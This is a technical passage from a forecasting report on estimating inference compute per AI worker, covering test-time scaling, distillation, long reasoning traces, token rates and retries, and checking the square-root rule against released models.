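A small model uses less compute per token, so a developer can also run it many times on the same problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose N, D and the number of attempts k together. They fix one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for running the model, 2Nk, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right.

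They fitted this to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. The best models were far smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9 percent of the problems, while the best Chinchilla model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3 percent. Both models had the same training budget, which gave the smaller one about 3,100 tokens per parameter. They also had the same running budget, which allowed the smaller model 27 attempts and the larger one about two. After fine-tuning, overtrained models still did better than Chinchilla models on all three tasks they tried, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters was less extreme.

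It is unknown whether this holds for models a thousand times larger, and counting any correct attempt as a success makes sense only where someone can easily recognise the right answer, as with code that must pass a test. The small model needs about a twelfth of the compute per token but makes about twelve times as many attempts, so each problem takes about the same compute as before. A forecaster who lowers the FLOP per token for this reason therefore has to raise the tokens per worker by the same factor. The same chips then run about as many workers as before, though each worker solves more of its problems.

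## Correcting for distillation

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly pretrain the best small models by distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. This complicates the square-root rule, which doesn't specify whether the student's training compute includes the compute used to train the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

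In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from which token came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of every other token. In distillation, a teacher model gives a probability to every possible token, perhaps 90 percent to "Canberra", 6 percent to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Developers often combine the two methods by minimising a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities.

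The teacher can also write text that the student trains on like any other text. This works even if the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, for example because a competitor owns the teacher.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training favours the tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does. Developers use this after pretraining as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Reinforcement learning usually gives only one reward per answer. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of the Qwen3 models reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the chip time. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a replication that also used a fraction of the compute.

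### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Some experiments varied the student's size and training length while keeping the teacher fixed, and others did the reverse. The paper fitted a formula to the results that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent. In this formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

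If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training until the compute used to train the student reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. If the compute used to train the teacher is counted too, ordinary training always gives the better model of a given size. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the developer already has a teacher or has other uses for it, such as selling access to it or training several students.

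A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired 24 teachers with a student of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Most of the teachers helped, including some smaller than the student. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's test scores by an average of 4.3 percent, while one with 8 billion parameters raised them by only 2.8 percent.

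These gains are relative to a student trained on the same number of tokens, not with the same compute. Training the student takes about 10 billion FLOP per token, and running the 8-billion-parameter teacher takes another 16 billion. The same total compute would train the student alone on about 128 billion tokens. Lu and Liu's results suggest that this longer training would have helped more than distillation on text like the training data. After 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, a model of the student's size had 8 percent lower perplexity (a measure that falls with the loss) than the undistilled student, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher lowered it by at most 4.3 percent. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the ordinary models in its comparison 1.42 to 1.44 times as many tokens, to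 match the compute spent on the teacher and the method's other additions.

On-policy distillation has similar limits. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, taught mathematics to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Making the teacher larger helped only until it was about the student's size. The smallest student got 40.8 percent of test questions right with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 37.7 percent with a 14-billion-parameter one. The largest student reached 87.3 percent. A small student can learn a lot from a teacher, but not everything a much larger teacher can do.

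### Three ways to count training compute

Suppose a developer trains a dense teacher with 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and runs the teacher on each of them to get its probabilities. The compute has three parts:

- Training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The teacher's forward passes take 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
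- Training the teacher takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the square-root rule gives a model size of √(C/120) parameters, where C could be any of three compute totals.

| What counts as training compute | Total FLOP | Size under the rule | Ratio to the student's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own run | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 5 |
| That run and the teacher's forward passes | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 208 billion | 10 |
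| Both, and the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 14 |

The student needs 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token in every row. Only the rule's prediction changes.

With the first count, overtraining explains the whole gap. The student trained on 500 tokens per parameter, 25 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the square root of 25 is 5. A forecaster who has already corrected for overtraining therefore doesn't need a separate correction for distillation. In this case, distillation changes how capable the student is for its size.

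The second count is the compute needed to produce one more student when the teacher already exists. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses it as the total compute for distillation. The third count also includes the teacher's training, which has to happen before the student can exist. It is the right one for forecasting when developers will first have enough compute to produce such a student.

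The second and third counts also depend on how many students share a teacher. If ten students of this size share one teacher and its stored probabilities, each student's share of the total is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gap is 6.6-fold. Students can't share stored probabilities in on-policy distillation, because the teacher has to score new text from each one. If the teacher instead writes 100 billion tokens of training text, the writing takes only 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the second count is almost the same as the first.

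None of these choices changes the exponent if developers keep the same proportions. Making both models ten times larger and training each on ten times as many tokens multiplies all three parts by 100, so the ratios in the table stay the same. Switching counts between models, however, can cause errors. Going from the first count to the third raises the training compute figure 8.3-fold without changing the student, so the rule would predict a 2.9-fold rise in compute per token that did not occur.

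The teacher also takes up 88 percent of the compute in this example, which is unusually high. Busbridge and colleagues find that for students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, it is best to divide compute roughly equally among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With that split, the third count is three times the first, and the predicted size differs by a factor of only 1.7.

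A developer that wanted only the student could skip the teacher and spend all 10²⁵ FLOP on training the student. But that would take 83 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the largest training sets mentioned earlier, so a shortage of text is another reason to distill.

### Which model to cost

The most capable model available determines when AI can first do a task. After that, the compute each AI worker needs depends on which available model can do the task with the least compute. This is often a smaller model released later.

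*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT FutureTech, found this division among real models. The study compared models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, with the price of running the test. At low and medium prices, most of the best models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The most accurate models were mainly closed.

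Using the frontier model's compute per token for every AI worker gives too few workers, but using the distilled model's gives too many, because the distilled model can't do everything the frontier model can. Epoch AI lists distillation among the ways to use more training compute to reduce inference compute at the same performance, but warns that these methods work only over a few orders of magnitude.

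A student can't be as small if it has to match the teacher's loss. Under the simplified loss formula in the previous section, a model needs at least 14 percent of a Chinchilla model's parameters to match its loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training with enough data, so the same limit should apply to students. The student in the example has only 10 percent of the teacher's parameters, so it shouldn't be able to match the teacher's loss. It could still match the teacher on many specific tasks, especially if the developer trains it for them.

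Training a student for particular tasks can make it worse at others. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) tested several methods on students half the size of their teacher. With one method, students lost more general knowledge as they trained on more task data. With another, which included the teacher's reasoning, they regained some of that knowledge. A student that can replace its teacher at translating contracts may therefore be no use for laboratory work.

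Operators can send easy tasks to the student and leave the rest to the teacher. If the student uses a tenth as much compute per token and handles 80 percent of the tokens, the average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent of the teacher's compute per token. The same chips can then run 3.6 times as many workers. Even a student that needed no compute could raise the number of workers only fivefold, because the teacher would still process 20 percent of the tokens. If mistakes force the teacher to redo a tenth of the student's work, the gain falls from 3.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The 80 percent is a guess, and it could be much lower for AI research than for answering customers' questions.

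Making the student takes 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP once the teacher exists, and the student then saves 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP on every token it processes. These savings equal the compute used to make the student after about 14 trillion tokens. A million AI workers, each processing 240,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in 60 days, so a developer with that many workers on suitable tasks would have a strong reason to distill.

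### The wait for a cheap equivalent

Distillation can't begin until the teacher is good enough to distill. In the example, making the student also takes slightly more compute than training the teacher did, so it would take slightly longer on the same cluster. A developer can shorten the wait by using more chips or fewer tokens.

Prices give a rough idea of how long the wait has been. Epoch AI collected prices and test scores for language models released up to early 2025. The table uses these data to show how long it took a later model to match an earlier one's score at a tenth of the price or less. MMLU is the set of exam-style questions described earlier, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. Prices are per million tokens.

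| Test | Earlier model | Price | Cheaper model | Price | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $15.00 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 15 |
| MMLU | GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | $2.19 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | $0.50 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 7 |
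| MATH-500 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | $0.26 | 2 |

The wait for a cheap equivalent depends on the task as well as the model. A cheap model matched GPT-4o on MATH-500 after two months, but none matched it on GPQA Diamond until five months later. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.10 to test matched the results $1.00 models had achieved about three months earlier.

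A seven-month wait for a distilled model makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts five years, but it takes up more than half of one that lasts a year. In a fast takeoff, much of the newly automated work would run on the frontier model, so forecasters should use that model's compute per token for those workers. AI might also speed up the development of distilled models, but training each one would still take time on the chips.

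### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

For each of six tests, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the prices of the successively cheaper models that reached a given score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower fall, by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. They offer three reasons for the difference, but Epoch AI's results cast doubt on two of them.

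The first is that they measured the price of running a whole test, which includes the extra tokens that newer models write. Epoch AI used the price per token and left out reasoning models, which use the most tokens. But when it calculated the cost of whole tests for six of its trends, the rates were similar. The largest difference was 200 times a year instead of 400. Token use could matter more for the reasoning models it left out.

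The second reason is the period covered. Gundlach's team used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and suggests that earlier falls may have been unusually fast. But Epoch AI found that excluding models from before January 2024 raised its median rate of price decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

The third reason, the number of models, is more convincing. Gundlach's team had 138 prices for GPQA Diamond alone, while Epoch AI had 36 separate price observations in total and fitted trends to as few as four. Short trends can produce extreme annual rates. On MATH-500, the price of matching GPT-4o fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, which would be about 1,200-fold over a year at the same pace.

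The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the trend is fitted. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* fitted a straight line to the same coding data in three standard ways and found that costs halved every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, which means they fell by factors of about 31, 365 or 3,200 a year.

The rate also depends on the level of capability, so no single rate suits both old and new capabilities. Gundlach's team grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

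Neither study isolates the effect of distillation on prices. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower margins or developers build sparser models, and Epoch AI did not try to separate these causes. Gundlach's team tried to remove the first two. They used only open-weight models, which many companies can sell, to limit the effect of margins, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30 percent a year. Prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including distillation, sparse architectures and better training data. To isolate distillation, researchers would need models that differ only in whether they had a teacher, as in Busbridge's experiments.

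Even the 3-fold figure holds only for open-weight models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives a factor of 0.85, or a slight rise in price, with a 90 percent interval from 0.43 to 1.70. The team suggests that many developers were aiming for speed or other abilities rather than a low price on this test.

The estimate is still relevant to how algorithmic progress divides between data and parameters, which had a large effect on worker counts in the takeoff models. If training efficiency grows 5-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls 2.2-fold a year when the savings come equally from data and parameters, and 5-fold when they come only from parameters. The estimated 3-fold fall lies between these rates, but its 90 percent intervals, about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond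 and 1.4 to 8 on AIME, include both. The comparison is also imperfect because distillation and overtraining reduce running compute by adding training compute.

A forecaster who lowers the compute per task by a factor of 3 each year has already included the average gains from distillation, sparsity and overtraining. Adding separate corrections for these gains would count them twice.

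## Correcting for long reasoning traces

Long reasoning traces increase the number of tokens a model uses, whereas sparsity, overtraining and distillation change how much compute it uses on each token. Training a model to think at length about mathematics problems doesn't change its number of parameters, N, so each token still takes about 2N FLOP. But if the model now writes 30 times as many tokens per problem, the same chips can solve only about a thirtieth as many problems in a day, which a forecaster who looks only at compute per token will miss.

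### Cost per task

The number of AI workers depends on the compute needed to finish a task:

FLOP per task = tokens × (2N + attention FLOP per token)

Attention is negligible for short texts but not for long ones. To produce a token, each layer compares it with every earlier token in the context, which is all the text the model has in view. The layer then adds up information from those tokens, giving more weight to the ones that match best. Both operations take one multiplication and one addition per earlier token for every value in the model's width. With L layers, width d and T earlier tokens, this gives

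attention FLOP per token = 4 × L × d × T

Over a task of n tokens, including the prompt, T averages n/2, so

FLOP per task ≈ 2Nn + 2Ldn²

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the second grows with the square of that length. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) has a similar formula for dense models, but it gives a lower result because it includes only one of the two attention operations for each generated token and leaves out the 2N FLOP for each prompt token.

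The table compares three uses of a dense model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which in the standard shape has 96 billion parameters. The first is a short answer, the second is a problem with a 30,000-token reasoning trace, and the third is a long task done by an agent, meaning a model that works in many steps with tools such as a code editor. In the first two cases, the prompt and the final answer are 1,000 tokens each.

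| Task | Tokens | Parameter FLOP (2Nn) | Attention FLOP | Total relative to the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Long reasoning trace | 32,000 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| Long agent run | 200,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 262 |

The reasoning trace uses 16 times as many tokens as the short answer and 20 times as much compute, so ignoring attention causes a modest error. The error is larger for the agent run, which uses 100 times as many tokens as the short answer and 262 times as much compute. For this model, attention takes as much compute as the parameters once a token has 60,000 others before it. A sparse model with the same layers and width but 20 billion active parameters would reach that point at 12,500 tokens. Some newer models apply attention to only part of the preceding text, which makes the attention term smaller,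 so a forecaster should check the architecture before using the formula.

Long contexts also take up memory, because chips store two lists of d numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, the model above needs 3.2 megabytes per token, or 640 gigabytes for a context of 200,000 tokens, enough to fill eight 80-gigabyte chips. Current models store far less, because their attention calculations share many of these numbers, but memory can still limit the number of agents before computing speed does. Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026) therefore uses the supply of memory to estimate that 33 million to 171 million agents could run a frontier model at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents, measured this way, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing speed had grown 2.6-fold.

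### Reinforcement learning and the square root

Developers teach models to write useful reasoning traces mainly through reinforcement learning. This adds to training compute but not to the number of parameters. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of total training compute C, only the remaining (1 − s)C went into pretraining, and the formula becomes

FLOP per token = 2√((1 − s)C/(6R))

When reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, s is one half, and applying the rule to total training compute overestimates the compute per token by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. At 10N FLOP per token, the same amount of compute would cover 1.2 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, or 40 million attempts of 30,000 tokens each. Training would then take 2.4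 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, for which the rule gives 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, but the model would still use 2 × 10¹¹.

If reinforcement learning's share of training compute is rising rather than constant, it lowers the measured exponent for a while as well as changing the level. Suppose a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 1 percent of pretraining compute, then scales up only reinforcement learning by a factor of 1,000. Reinforcement learning now uses ten times as much compute as pretraining, and total training compute has risen about 11-fold. The rule predicts that each token takes 3.3 times as much compute as before, but the actual amount is unchanged. As with a one-off change in R, the exponent returns to one half if the developer later scales up both stages together.

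The correction overlaps with horizon length, the factor in Bio Anchors that raises training compute for skills with slow feedback. A forecaster who has already divided training compute by a horizon factor to account for long reinforcement learning runs shouldn't remove that compute again.

Reinforcement learning also strengthens the case for overtraining, because the model has to generate all those attempts and a smaller model does so with less compute. Compute spent on reinforcement learning enters the earlier formula for the best ratio of tokens to parameters in the same way as compute spent serving users. If pretraining, reinforcement learning and later use each take the same amount of compute, the best ratio is about 460 tokens per parameter, compared with 145 without reinforcement learning. This assumes that a small model needs no more attempts than a large one, which may well be false.

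### What the extra tokens buy

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from writing more. Ord used Epoch AI's test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed 3.7 was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against its output tokens and fitted a line to estimate what it would score if it wrote as little as the older model. The gap between that score and the older model's is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

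| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the reasoning model got its best score with its longest traces, which had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. That is about five doublings in length for a gain of 28 points, or a little under 6 points per doubling. The 6-point gain at equal length is therefore worth about one doubling, so the reasoning model could match the older model's score with roughly half the tokens.

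The two causes behind these shares aren't independent. The older model probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the extra length helped only because of the training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to each cause. But they measured the training effect by switching the reasoning mode off, and Ord points out that the model then still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. His own estimate rests on one pair of models, and he would like to see it repeated for other companies' models and successive generations of reasoning models.

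MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that scores plotted against the logarithm of compute usually form an S-curve whose middle looks straight. It adds that such a chart can't show whether a model is reasoning well or would have done as well by brute force. A forecaster who extends the straight section will therefore overestimate what more tokens can do for a task the model can't yet handle.

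Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they generate, so the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8 percent of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78 percent below GPT-5.2's but cost 22 percent more over all the tasks, so it must have used roughly 5.5 times as many tokens.

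Requests have also become longer outside tests. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. According to secondary accounts of the study, the average prompt grew about fourfold and the average output about threefold. Some of this growth comes from people giving models bigger jobs, so a forecaster can't use it to determine how many tokens a fixed job takes.

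### Whether the burden lasts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning by itself improves answers of a fixed length too slowly to drive AI progress, and that most of its benefit comes from making longer chains of thought useful. A developer can spread training compute over every later use of a model, but has to provide the compute for a long reasoning trace each time. Ord concludes that further progress will keep requiring extra compute for each use.

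Ord bases part of his argument on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. The estimate is sensitive to the slopes, and calculating it directly from the four scores gives about 4,000 times instead.

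Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer output, but disputes both the 10,000 figure and the idea that the inference burden will last. The chart behind that figure has few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites much smaller experiments in which one method produced more than twice the gain of another for each increase in reinforcement learning compute.

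Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was nearly three times as expensive. Epoch AI estimates from this and other evidence that the cost generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It also warns that distilled models tend to perform better on tests than in other use, and that the decline could slow if small models can't hold enough general ability.

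Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why compute per task has risen. Models may use more tokens on the same task, or people may give them longer tasks. Only the first reduces the number of AI workers. If a task that takes a person ten hours uses ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, each hour of human work still takes the same number of tokens. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. This share has not increased as horizons have lengthened, which suggests that longer tasks explain most of the rise.

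A larger measurement supports Epoch AI's position when performance is held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman track the cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They find that it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They use the cheapest way to reach each score across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

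The trend in the price of a task across the whole market is less clear. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from test scores. Its regression found that, at constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. All of that fall came from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. The average posted price rose slightly.

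Zhu calculated the price per task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it needed to complete a fixed set of tests. Zhu reported a result for this measure in the August 2026 version of the paper but withdrew it in the November version. The three series in the November version cover different periods. Their central estimates are a 36 percent annual rise, a 120 percent rise and a 38 percent fall, and every interval includes no change. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold fall. Prices per token and per task may be moving in different directions, but nobody has yet shown this for the market as a whole.

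Ord's case therefore holds best for abilities that have just appeared, and Epoch AI's for abilities that have been around for a year or more. If a new ability takes 30 times as many tokens as earlier work, a cost decline of 5- to 10-fold a year would cancel the increase in about 18 to 25 months. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which are already included in a takeoff model's stock of compute. If we remove that part, using Hao and Merrill's figure of a 1.37-fold annual improvement in FLOP per dollar, canceling the increase would take about 21 to 32 months. Like the wait for a distilled model, this delay matters mainly in a fast takeoff.

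### Tokens per second per worker

The worker formula needs a number of tokens per second for each AI worker. The most direct definition is

tokens per second per worker = tokens used for an hour of human work ÷ 3,600

As before, a third of this rate is enough if the AI spreads an eight-hour day's work over 24 hours.

Many forecasters start from human speed instead. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 3 tokens per second. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, estimates a person's total output at about 20,000 words a day, or slightly less than 1 token per second over eight hours. Epoch AI's figure for human thought is 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words per second as 50 times human thinking speed, which makes human speed 10 words, or 13 tokens, per second. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of how many copies of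 GPT-4 OpenAI could run, which also uses 10 words per second.

None of these figures measures how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work. People also think without words, and a model can do some of its thinking inside a single forward pass. Human speed is a reasonable guess for a future model that uses as few words as people do, but it doesn't describe current agents.

Forecasters can use agent logs to correct for long reasoning traces, as long as they count the right tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens used by coding agents at list prices for the Kimi K3 model. Cached input made up 90 percent of tokens at low thinking effort and 94 percent at maximum effort. Cached input is text that the model processed at an earlier step, and software logs it again each time the agent takes another step. Chips reuse the stored results, so these tokens don't need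 another 2N FLOP each, although the model still has to compute attention over them.

Only fresh input and output tokens need a full forward pass. Together they were 10 percent of the tokens at low effort and less than 6 percent at maximum effort. Multiplying the whole logged total by 2N would overestimate the compute for these forward passes by a factor of about 10 to 18. Counting only the output would underestimate it, since output was less than half of the fresh input and output combined.

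Costs on tasks with known human times give another estimate. If a person costs $100 an hour, Redwood Research's figure of 3 percent of human cost implies $3 of AI use per hour of human work. Output accounted for about half the bill in the coding logs, so $1.50 would buy 150,000 output tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million. Adding fresh input in the same proportions as the logs brings the total to between 340,000 and 420,000 newly processed tokens, or about 100 per second of human work. This estimate depends heavily on the two assumed prices. For example, doubling the price per token would halve the number of tokens.

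*Compute as People*, a newsletter by caseymilkweed, gives its result in chip time rather than tokens. It estimates that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, for tasks that models can already solve. That is equivalent to half a chip running for the full hour. If the chip does 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as in the first section's example, half a chip could process 250 tokens per second at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The estimate is based on prices, which include the seller's margin and any time the chip is idle, so 250 is probably higher than the number of tokens actually used per second.

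| Basis | Tokens per second for an hour of human work | Spread over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person's daily output of words | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Human speech | 3 | 1 |
| Human thought | 8 | 3 |
| 10 words per second | 13 | 4 |
| 3 percent of human cost, with the prices assumed above | about 100 | about 33 |
| Half an H100 per expert | 250 | 83 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 300, far more than any disagreement over the exponent in the square-root rule would produce. Much of the spread comes from the choice between matching human speed and measuring AI work. The last two rows are more relevant to forecasting what current chips could do with current agents. A forecaster who prefers 10 tokens per second for a later date is assuming roughly a tenfold improvement in token use, so including that improvement again in a falling cost per task would count it twice.

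The token rate assigned to one AI worker also has to match the amount of work that worker does. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second. But it also estimates that each one could produce as much code and as many documents as 10 to 100 people, so one human-equivalent worker would need only 1 to 10 tokens per second for that work. For tasks in ordinary desktop software, the post estimates that AI will be no faster than a person, and it cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. For those tasks, 100 tokens per second would supply one human-equivalent worker or less.

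### Failed runs, retries and parallel samples

All of these rates are too low if they count only the run that succeeded. Suppose an agent makes k attempts at a task in parallel, each using t tokens, and then spends v tokens choosing and checking the best one. If each such round produces an acceptable result with probability p, and the agent repeats failed rounds, then on average

tokens per finished task = (k × t + v) ÷ p

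A model that makes four attempts at a task, using 100,000 tokens for each, and then spends 50,000 tokens checking them uses 450,000 tokens in total. If this process succeeds 75 percent of the time, each finished task takes 600,000 tokens on average, six times as many as a single run. If the task would take a person an hour, matching that pace requires 167 tokens per second instead of 28.

Using fewer tokens on each attempt can increase the total needed for a success. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given the raw description of one programming problem solved it 47 percent of the time at low thinking effort and 99 percent at high effort. With retries, low effort needs about 2.1 runs per success, so it saves tokens only if each run uses less than about half as many as a high-effort run. With a more structured description, the agents solved the same problem 99.6 percent of the time.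 Extra work by the person who set the task replaced extra tokens, so a forecast of fully automated work would need to have an AI worker write the description too.

Dividing by p also assumes that each round has an independent chance of success. A model that succeeds on half of all tasks may solve some every time and others never. Retrying the tasks it never solves only uses up compute, so they should count as work the AI can't yet do. The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure. A failed test reveals a bug in seconds, but work may continue for weeks on a flawed research plan before anyone finds the mistake, and the tokens used in that work should count toward the task's compute.

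## Checking the rule against released models

The rule is easy to test on a model whose developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens. The training compute C is 6 times the product of these two numbers, and the rule predicts √(C/120) active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Dividing the actual number of active parameters by the predicted number shows how far off the rule is. This ratio equals √(20/R), where R is the model's training tokens per active parameter, so testing the rule means checking whether developers still train on about 20 tokens per parameter and, if not, whether R changes with training compute.

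### Why the rule of thumb fitted in 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson illustrated their rule of thumb with a plot of language models published since 2012. For most of these models, the compute for a single inference was close to the square root of training compute, though they note significant variability. The data came from a 2022 Epoch AI dataset. Hoffmann's team published the Chinchilla result in March of that year, so most of the plotted models must predate it.

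√C itself fitted these models because of their age, although the Chinchilla ratio gives √(C/30). A dense model's compute per token, 2N, equals √C only if the model is trained on two thirds of a token per parameter. Before Chinchilla, developers built large models and trained them briefly, so they came fairly close to that ratio. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.7 training tokens per parameter, needs 62 percent of √C for each token, and Google's PaLM needs 68 percent. Chinchilla needs 18 percent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, needs 1.5 percent, so using √C would overestimate its compute per token 65-fold.

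Villalobos and Atkinson expected a shift in this direction, at least for models that companies sell at scale.

### Twelve models with published figures

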